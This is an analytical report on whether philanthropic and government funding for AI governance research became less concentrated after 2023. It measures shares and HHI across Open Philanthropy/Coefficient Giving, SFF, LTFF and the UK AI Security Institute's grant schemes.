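# Whether AI governance funding became less concentrated after 2023

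## Who paid for AI governance research in 2023, and how concentration is measured

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards, company practices and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers ask, for example, whether a government should license the most capable models, what a company should have to show before it releases one, and how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They work mostly in think tanks, universities and small non-profit institutes, and they depend on grants. One of those institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in its annual report that governments and companies felt pressure to act on AI but did not know what to do, and that concrete policy proposals were in short supply (GovAI, 2023).

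Until 2023, one philanthropic organisation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), provided a large part of the funding for AI governance research. Since then, governments, AI companies, traditional foundations and newly rich donors have started funding it too. Whether this made the funding less concentrated depends heavily on how one measures concentration.

Funding for AI governance research is hard to isolate because most published tallies cover AI safety funding, a wider category that also includes training programmes and technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. The boundary between governance and technical research is unclear even to funders. Open Philanthropy's definition of governance includes government policy proposals, company safety practices and "technical AI governance", which covers model evaluations and cybersecurity for model weights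 (the files that hold a trained model). Another funder could reasonably classify those last two as technical safety.

### The funders up to 2023

Open Philanthropy's chief executive explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that it recommends grants but does not ultimately control the money, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Because Open Philanthropy mostly chooses what their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for, it makes sense to treat the two organizations as a single funder, which is the largest.

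In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest AI governance grant, $55 million over five years to launch a think tank at Georgetown University called the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant, argued that governments would soon face large decisions about AI, that good advice could matter a great deal, and that national security circles tended to confuse technological superiority with security. It also raised the concern that the new centre might provoke regulation too early.

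Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the other large individual donor. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), six "Recommenders" took part in the first round of 2023, each stating how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. The funders decide how far to defer to each Recommender, an algorithm works through the possible allocations, and the funders can then adjust the result. By design, the process favours an applicant that one Recommender is excited about over one that everybody finds acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, also funded that round.

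The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives much smaller grants, often to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. About half of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund looked likely to outgrow all the other funders. It launched in February, and the fund's own *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. Of these, 76, worth $20 million, concerned AI. The fund had also given more than 100 "regrantors" discretionary budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, partly to cover its own blind spots and bring in a wider range of viewpoints. Although many people chose the grants, the money came mainly from Sam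 Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

That fortune disappeared in a week, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The same day, the Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described grantees still waiting for promised money and others trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, and that its collapse left a sizable gap. Some of the concentration visible in 2023 was therefore recent, because a rival funder had just collapsed.

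### The charge that one funder narrows a field

Critics argue that a field with one dominant funder drifts towards that funder's questions. This can happen without instructions from the funder, because researchers apply for the grants on offer, institutes hire for the projects they can fund, and subjects without a sponsor lose people. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), the best-known version of this criticism, traced Open Philanthropy's money to think tanks, federal agencies and congressional offices. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on threats to human survival would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar complaint about Congress and added that the movement around the funder was reaching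 students while their views were still forming.

The recipients disagreed. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research projects, and a spokesperson for the RAND Corporation, another grantee, said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Berger replied that grantees disagree profoundly among themselves about how likely catastrophic risks are and what form they would take. Open Philanthropy was itself unsure about the answers. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring laxer states. But the critics' complaint is about which questions get asked, so Berger's reply is weaker than it sounds. People can disagree about the odds of a catastrophe while all of them study catastrophes. Politico's reporting is good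 on who paid whom, but it does not compare what researchers studied with and without the money.

By October 2025, the funder had conceded part of the point. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and that other donors could correct their blind spots. Its example was the funder's own slowness to expand grants for technical safety work.

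### The 2023 baseline

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, last updated in January 2025, provides the most useful public count for 2023. He added up AI safety grants by year from the published databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds. He sometimes had to estimate the AI safety share when a fund covered several causes. For example, LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023, and he judged that about two thirds of it went to AI safety. His totals for the year are about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from LTFF.

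A funder's share is its giving divided by the total for all the funders counted. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny funders, to 10,000, when there is only one.

| Funder | Giving in 2023 | Share of total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46.0M | 57.3% | 3,282 |
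| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30.0M | 37.4% | 1,396 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3M | 5.4% | 29 |
| Total | $80.3M | 100% | about 4,700 |

Three equal funders would score 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by the score of 4,700 gives 2.1, so the money was about as concentrated as if two equal funders had supplied nearly all of it.

The share and the index can change independently. If SFF's $30 million had come from ten unconnected donors giving $3 million each, Open Philanthropy's share would still be 57%, but the index would fall to about 3,450. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down could then have applied to ten other donors. Both numbers are therefore worth keeping.

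McAleese says he excluded work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation because he set out to measure research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones. A foundation that spent millions on algorithmic discrimination in 2023 therefore does not appear in his table, although many people would call that governance research, and leaving it out makes the largest funder's share look larger. His chart also omits most individual donors, academic grants, company spending and the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Outsiders can't see grants that a funder keeps off its public database, so *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a tally from mid-2026, had no total for Coefficient Giving's nonpublic AI grants.

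### Why a single year misleads

Funders usually record a grant in the year they award it, even when the money has to last several years. The effect is large for CSET. After the $55 million grant of January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in January 2021 and, by its own records, $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. (A CSET announcement put the 2021 funding at $42 million, but Good Ventures' database also lists $38.92 million, so that figure is safer to use.) The two 2021 awards total $46.9 million, slightly more than McAleese's total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023.

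If the two grants with stated terms are spread evenly over their lifetimes, the 2019 grant supplies $11 million a year and the August 2021 grant about $13 million, so CSET had about $24 million of Open Philanthropy's money to spend in 2023. A count by award date leaves out all of it. Adding it to the baseline would raise the largest funder's share from 57% to about 67%. This is only a partial correction, because a full one would also move part of the multi-year grants awarded in 2023 into later years, but it gives a rough sense of the error's size.

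The year was also unusual for both big funders. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a separate count based on Open Philanthropy's grants database, put Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding model evaluations, at $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. Berger confirms that the organisation's giving on catastrophic risks had not yet grown much in 2023, because it was hiring the staff to do it. SFF, by contrast, gave unusually large amounts that year. McAleese puts its AI safety giving since 2019 at about $53 million, so the $30 million of 2023 would be more than half of that total.

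McAleese's running totals show much more concentrated funding than his 2023 figures. He puts Open Philanthropy's grants at about $336 million since 2017, SFF's at $53 million since 2019 and LTFF's at roughly $10 million since 2017. That gives Open Philanthropy an 84% share and an HHI of about 7,300. Including the $32 million that he estimates the FTX Future Fund gave to AI safety lowers the share to 78%. The totals may not all run to the same month, so the second digit of each share is unreliable. Even so, it is much easier to report a decline after 2023 from a baseline of 84% than from one of 57%.

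The best baseline would be a 2021–2023 average for governance grants alone, but the public database does not allow one because Good Ventures files its AI grants under one label, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", without separating governance from technical work. The *Brief analysis* sorted the grants by hand into policy and non-policy, mostly from their titles, and warns of errors. It counts $43.4 million of the 2023 grants as technical, which would leave only $2.6 million of McAleese's $46 million total for governance and evaluations together. Yet Politico reported a single grant of $5.5 million to RAND in April 2023 for research on potential risks from advanced AI. The two counts therefore cannot cover the same set of grants, and McAleese's total may well miss a good deal of governance money.

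The two CSET awards of 2021 and the RAND grant of 2023 total $52.4 million, or about $17.5 million a year from 2021 through 2023. The true average is higher, but nobody has published the figure.

### Choosing the denominator

A funder's share depends on which funders and kinds of spending are counted in the total. McAleese lists several sources of money that he left out of his chart, and adding them back changes that share a great deal.

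| What counts as the total for 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three grantmakers | $80M | 57% |
| Plus grant funds announced by AI companies ($20M), academic funding ($11M) and small donors ($2M) | $113M | 41% |
| Plus the cost of safety teams inside four AI companies ($32M) | $145M | 32% |
| Plus the British government's £100M for an AI taskforce (about $125M) | $270M | 17% |

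The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rows measure different things. The lower rows come closer to showing how much of society's effort on AI safety depends on one donor, although the company figure is uncertain. McAleese estimated it by multiplying guesses at team size by median salary and then doubling the result, and his range runs from $19 million to $54 million. The top row comes much closer to describing the situation of a governance researcher looking for a grant in 2023. That researcher could not apply for the salary budget of a company's safety team, and the $10 million that OpenAI announced was for technical research.

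The lower rows also mix money promised with money paid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced its $10 million fund in late October 2023 and OpenAI followed in mid-December, so researchers can have received very little of either before the year ended. The British figure was also an initial commitment. Payments better show what researchers could spend, but few funders publish them. Even Tallinn, who reports his giving in unusual detail, has to account for delays. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) keeps 2024 grants that were paid late separate from his total for early 2025. The FTX Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, but they had used about $31 million by June 2022. McAleese stops his count in August because many recipients of later grants had to give the money back.

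Regranting can also lead to double counting, since the same dollar can appear once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from the Open Philanthropy column to prevent this. SFF's Speculation Grants, which are early payments to applicants still under review, could also be counted twice, so SFF deducted them from the final awards in *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*. SFF's second round of 2023 came to $21.29 million, but SFF noted that this included $9.62 million in grants recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. Listing Lightspeed separately without subtracting its grants from SFF's total would count that money twice.

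Even after duplicates are removed, a grant may be credited to a funder that received the money from another funder. LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, a little under half of what it granted that year. If the same proportion holds for its AI grants, about $2 million of the $4.3 million it granted for AI came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. Counting that $2 million as Open Philanthropy's raises the largest funder's share to 60% and the HHI to nearly 5,000, although total funding stays the same.

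### Four tests for a new funder

Even a large new funder can change little for governance researchers. Its effect depends on how much it paid, whether its money was independent, whether the money reached researchers outside its own staff, and what questions it paid them to ask.

Each funding amount needs a date, a duration and an indication of whether the funder has paid it yet. A five-year pledge of $50 million should be compared with annual budgets as $10 million a year. If a programme also covers technical safety, its announced total is an upper limit on what governance researchers received, and they sometimes received far less.

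A funder's independence depends on where its money comes from and who chooses its grants. About half of LTFF's budget did not come from an independent source. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on AI safety, which might otherwise be counted as entirely public money. It is harder to trace who chooses the grants. Open Philanthropy also advises other donors, and a donor who follows that advice adds money without making an independent choice. The amount given this way is disputed. One commenter on an online forum estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, the head of Open Philanthropy's governance team said that this was untrue, particularly for the team's own area, but gave no figure.

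Donations from independent funders can also lead the largest funder to give more. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. At an institute with such a rule, new donors could double the budget without changing the largest funder's share.

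Reach describes whether people outside the payer's own staff could get the money, and on what terms. This distinguishes grants from payroll. A government institute that hires a hundred evaluators adds to knowledge of AI risk, and perhaps to the job market for governance researchers, but a professor with an inconvenient idea cannot apply to it for a salary.

The last test bears most directly on the narrowing charge. A request for proposals names the subjects a funder will pay for, and a list of awards records what it funded. Either can reveal that a new funder is supporting the same kind of work as existing ones. The FTX Future Fund had its own source of money and, by Berger's account, supported some of the organisations that Open Philanthropy was already funding. A second funder of that kind can sharply lower a field's HHI without changing the questions its researchers study. Conversely,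 one funder with broad interests may support work that a dozen like-minded funders would all turn down.

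## How the largest funder itself grew: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

New funders reduce the largest funder's share only if combined spending by all the other funders grows faster than the largest funder's. That became harder to achieve after 2023 because Open Philanthropy's AI spending multiplied.

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, gave the broadest figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. She put commitments to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly training and recruiting people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The other funders together would have had to increase their giving about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 to keep Coefficient Giving's share from rising.

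Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that technical safety funding rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A year earlier, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), he had called the previous pace too slow. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to see that more capable models made safety experiments more worthwhile.

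| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants | $46M | $157M | no figure |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| AI governance grants | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| All causes | roughly $650M | over $1B | about $2B expected |
| Of which from donors other than Good Ventures | over $100M | over $200M | no figure |

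The 2024 figure for all causes is inferred from Berger's statement that total giving rose by more than half in 2025. The forecast of $2 billion for 2026 comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The totals are weak evidence of AI funding because they also include global health, farm animal welfare and much else. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation from $175 million to $1 billion for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective global health programmes.

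The 2026 figure for AI also needs care because it includes money promised for later years. Oehlsen's examples include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Spread evenly, those two grants provide about $58 million a year, well under half of their total value. Still, the growth surprised the people directing it. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but about six months later Oehlsen expected it to nearly triple.

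### The missing governance figure

Coefficient Giving has not published a comparable total for AI governance, and it is unclear whether the $351 million includes governance grants. Its label for that figure does not mention governance, but Oehlsen cited the Epoch AI grant as an example of the growth, and Berger had earlier listed Epoch's work among the achievements of the governance team's grantees.

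If the total includes governance, subtracting the technical grants leaves $194 million in 2025 for governance, security and fieldbuilding together, up from $122 million in 2024. That remainder grew by 59% while technical grants grew by 241%, so governance probably became a smaller share of the largest funder's AI funding even if it received more money. If the total excludes governance, outsiders have no upper bound on governance funding.

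Individual grants give a minimum for the funder's spending on AI governance, though a low one. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements. Two more grants gave GovAI about $3 million. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put it into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. These grants, all made after July 2024, total $20.5 million.

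Adding up the rest of the public database would not close the gap. Berger said the database generally omits grants by other donors whom the organisation advises, and that he might retire it. An older cumulative figure doesn't help either. *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice to Other Donors* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put total AI safety giving at more than $580 million. But the commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million, and CSET and OpenAI had received about $132 million between them by 2021, so the two counts probably define the field differently.

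### From an open call to a search for founders

In 2024 the governance team opened its first request for proposals (RFP), the closest thing the largest funder had to a public front door for governance researchers. It closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* named six subjects, the same ones that Open Philanthropy had announced at the start:

- technical AI governance, such as tracking computing power, testing models and securing their weights;
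- policy development, which meant working out government proposals in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out;
- frontier company policy, including incident reporting, outside audits and "red lines" that would trigger extra precautions;
- international governance, especially cooperation between the main states;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, for instance forecasts of how quickly AI will advance.

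Anyone in any country could apply, whether independently or from a university, non-profit or company. The team generally preferred researchers at an established institution. Applicants first wrote an expression of interest, which the team suggested should take no more than an hour. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Smaller projects were supposed to try other funders first.

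The RFP allowed a range of methods and opinions but was much stricter about subject. The team expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but it excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. A study of discrimination by hiring software, for example, would not have qualified. The critics in Politico's reporting complained about something similar, although they were describing influence, while the RFP only states a preference.

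Coefficient Giving expected its governance grants to keep growing in 2026. It closed the RFP because it wanted staff to spend more time identifying gaps themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by one of its grantmaking leads, describes this approach, in which staff decide what the field lacks, recruit a founder to supply it, and help the new organisation start quickly. The examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised outside auditors, all of which are governance projects or close to it.

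*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* shows that the team had already been looking for recruiters to find such people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched alongside Oehlsen's update, turned the search into a public call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives". Its premise is that some critical problems have no organisation responsible for them. Oehlsen particularly had in mind staff at the leading AI companies who might do more good by starting something of their own. The call covers AI safety generally and has no separate budget for governance.

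People can still apply for funding through Tailwind, but it suits those who want to build an institution. A law professor who wants $300,000 for a study of liability has lost the programme designed for that kind of project, at least until Coefficient Giving opens another. The professor's idea also has to compete with a list of gaps drawn up by the funder. Berger warned of this danger in his 2025 letter, where he described the "strategic funder" trap of assuming that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He wanted staff to take more ownership of problems without falling into that trap, which is difficult when the same people choose the problem, the founder and the budget.

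One newer programme funds work beyond catastrophic risk. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals, worth $10–30 million in total, for research and policy development to help AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly for the global poor. The money is part of its global health work and is small compared with its safety budget.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a technical organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the award into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

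Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, automate much of the research, and grow to 40 to 80 people within two years. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June 2026 under its first name, Sequent. The founders came from Timaeus, an alignment research group, and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

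Geoffrey Irving, the best known of them, appears in Resolution's launch announcement as chief scientist of the British institute, though he was already leaving. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, would start a non-profit, and would keep advising the institute. 80,000 Hours later introduced him as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist.

The full award exceeds the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. Even the guaranteed part exceeds the $102 million that CSET received in its three awards of 2019 and 2021. None of the money goes directly to governance researchers, but the whole grant would count towards the largest funder's share in any tally of AI safety funding.

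Resolution also complicates the count of independent organisations. Its senior researchers came from a government institute, and it depends, for now, on one philanthropic funder. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, which he took as a reason for philanthropy to build expertise outside them. That may well be right for safety research, but it also means that the largest funder can grow partly by paying, through its grantees, people whom a government used to pay. Resolution's award also includes a small budget for making its own grants, which will still be Coefficient Giving's money.

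### The funder's own case for more funders

Coefficient Giving argued publicly for more competition during this growth. In its October 2025 essay, it conceded that it and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, and it named work that Good Ventures would not support. For example, it said some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit" for the foundation. Such a group could get nothing from Good Ventures even if it persuaded Coefficient Giving's staff that its project was excellent.

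The essay next argues that a policy think tank's donors affect who will listen to it, whereas a charity distributing bed nets can use anyone's money. A right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European law benefits from having European ones. More money from Good Ventures can't provide these benefits.

Many grantees limit the share of their money that comes from any one source, which creates what the essay calls an implicit "match" from Good Ventures. Suppose an institute will take up to half its income from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere. Good Ventures can give at most $1 million. If a new donor adds $500,000, Good Ventures can give up to $1.5 million. In general, if the largest funder's share is limited to *c*, each dollar from other donors lets that funder give up to *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars more. At 40% that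 is 67 cents, and at one third it is 50 cents.

The match works only when Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows. It also works in reverse, so if the donor of $500,000 leaves, the institute must turn away $500,000 from Good Ventures or break its rule. Outside donors therefore matter more to such an institute than their share of its budget suggests. Their money also seems to be scarcer. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists the search for other funders among the reasons good organisations still have funding gaps, because money from outside Coefficient Giving is harder to find.

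For these reasons, the October 2025 essay claimed that Coefficient Giving could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. The organisation publishes no calculation behind that range, and it was recruiting donors to advise, so the range deserves some scepticism. The reasoning is sound, though, because if Good Ventures has already funded nearly everything it can and wants to fund, the projects it cannot fund will include some very good ones.

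The same essay put climate philanthropy at about $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was some 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security, several times the $168 million Coefficient Giving reported for that year. The two figures may again cover different work, but the gap casts some doubt on the view that the field has hardly any other funding.

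### Many donors, one adviser

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to mark a change in its business. It turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also offered custom "menus" of grants to donors who preferred to choose their own, especially in fields where it thought a wider range of funders mattered. Berger had already written that it was "increasingly incorrect" to see the organisation as a unified funder, because its donors have different preferences and their money is not interchangeable.

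The organisation's funding had diversified a little. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed in 2024, and their total more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, about a fifth of that year's giving. On these rounded figures, however, Good Ventures' contribution rose by more than $200 million, roughly twice the other donors' combined increase.

Very little of the outside money can have reached AI governance. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health. The two large pooled funds that Coefficient Giving had launched by then were for lead poisoning and for economic growth and scientific progress. For AI, it typically advised donors one at a time, and in 2024 such advice moved only tens of millions of dollars across nearly all its causes. It has not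 said how much of that went to AI or to AI governance. The amount could grow quickly, since by May 2026 its AI staff were advising dozens of funders, some with billions to give.

Whether such money is less concentrated depends on whether one counts by donor or by the adviser choosing the grants. If Good Ventures gave a field $80 million and twenty other donors gave $1 million each, all on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, the HHI would be 6,420 by donor but 10,000 by adviser, because one organisation would have selected every grant.

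The lower number reflects a real benefit. If one fortune collapsed, as Sam Bankman-Fried's did, twenty other donors would remain. They can also pay for projects that Good Ventures declines, and a donor choosing from a list of options may reject the one the adviser likes best. Donors sometimes take the initiative, too. The lead poisoning fund began after a donor independently chose the problem and proposed pooling money.

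The higher number is more realistic for a researcher whose idea Coefficient Giving's staff dislike or never read. The governance RFP let applicants agree to have their proposals shown to more than 20 other philanthropists, which saved them from applying to each one separately but meant that their proposals reached all those donors through the same team. Coefficient Giving also said that people had replaced money as its biggest bottleneck, and adding donors who rely on the same team does not give that team more time to review proposals. A commenter on the May 2026 recruiting post asked why it needed so many specialists when the Survival and Flourishing Fund could distribute millions with temporary grantmakers. The author replied that creating new organisations takes far more time than responding to applications.

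Advised donors who join a pooled fund give up almost all choice over grants, while those who use a custom menu keep some. Separate advisers, such as Longview Philanthropy, offer donors more independence from Coefficient Giving, although Coefficient Giving gave Longview early operating support.

Grant decisions can also become less concentrated within a single organisation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. In July 2026, the organisation moved American AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser's governance team to Caleb Watney, who was hiring his own grantmakers (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Muehlhauser's team kept the rest of governance and international policy. A researcher turned down by one team may now get a different answer from the other, though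 both report to the same leadership and spend largely the same fortune. Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving had supported from its early days.

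## British public money: the AI Security Institute, ARIA and the research councils

The British government was one of the first new funders. It promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and gets its core budget from the Treasury, so Coefficient Giving cannot raise or cut that budget. However, most of the money appears to pay for the government's own researchers and tests, and most of the grants go to technical work.

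### The institute's budget

The founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The institute is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model. But DSIT wanted it to build tools for governance, such as methods for checking that companies follow the rules, so some of its computer science work also serves governance.

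DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £240 million in total from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £60 million a year. The department expected this to maintain current operations, though inflation will make £60 million worth less each year. The earlier £100 million was an initial commitment and the £66 million is a budget for a single year, so the difference between them does not in itself show a cut. DSIT also warned that its final spending may differ from these plans.

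The institute is large compared with most AI safety funders, but Coefficient Giving is growing faster. The institute's 2025/26 budget is worth $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, the rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That is a quarter of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The £60 million for 2026/27 is worth about $80 million, or 8% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Some of that $1 billion is for later years, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but a flat budget will clearly shrink relative to the spending of a funder growing this fast.

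DSIT's plan does not divide the institute's budget between staff, computing and grants. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A governance researcher at a university cannot apply for the money spent on staff and testing but can use some of what it pays for, including Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers what advanced systems can do in areas such as cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology.

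### How much goes to outside researchers

The institute has run three grant schemes for people outside government.

| Scheme | Money announced | Awards | Who could apply | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | Up to £8.5M | 20, up to £200,000 each | Researchers in any field with a British host | Protecting infrastructure and society |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5M | £50,000–£200,000 each | Universities and non-profits in any country | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
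| Alignment Project (2025) | Over £27M, including partners' money | 60, typically £50,000–£1M each | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Alignment and control of AI systems |

The announced totals come to about £40 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. If the institute paid for everything else and the projects take about two years, its outside grants cost roughly £17 million a year, or about a quarter of its 2025/26 budget. The real share is probably lower, since OpenAI was one of many partners in the Alignment Project and the 20 systemic grants used less than half of the £8.5 million.

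### Sorting the Systemic Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, announced these grants in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. They were meant more to protect the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport networks, than to change the models. Universities, businesses, civil society organisations and parts of government could host the grants, according to DSIT's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024).

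The AI Security Institute suggested several AI governance questions, including how reports of AI incidents could reach people able to act on them, how market structure affects risk, and how insurers could price AI risks better.

The AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for its Systemic Safety Grants. According to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. Each grant was limited to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million.

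The institute published the title and host of every project, so the list can show how much of this money went to governance. The sorting below relies on those titles and the institute's short descriptions of the themes.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems behave, or how to build them | 10 | Certifying AI agents that operate computers; running models confidentially; cooperation between AI agents |
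| AI in workplaces, professions and public life | 8 | AI in judicial decisions; oversight of language models in clinics; disinformation during security incidents |
| Rules and procedures for managing AI | 2 | Investigating AI safety incidents; ethical guidance for AI in the public sector |

Governance therefore accounts for between 10% and 50% of the awards, depending on how many of the eight projects in the middle row count as governance. A study of AI in the courts would count if it produced rules for judges, but not if it produced software. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, leads a project on high-hazard industries that probably leans towards governance. The technical row includes a Leeds project on telecoms that has "governance" in its title but mainly studies how AI agents make decisions and cooperate.

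Even on the most generous count, ten governance projects together received at most £2 million (about $2.7 million). Good Ventures' 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was more than four times as large.

The scheme's projects include AI risk training for union members, work on the privacy of people near AI-equipped wearable devices, and tools that help people judge whether information is reliable. Critics in 2023 thought Open Philanthropy's influence was pushing similar subjects aside. Most of this publicly funded work would have struggled to qualify under the governance RFP of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder.

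That breadth did not last. In 2023 DSIT had listed societal impacts, including bias, discrimination and effects on democracy, as one of the institute's four early testing priorities. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The two later grant schemes are closer to this narrower purpose.

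### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its total at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects at the permitted grant sizes. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gave 1 August 2025 as the closing date.

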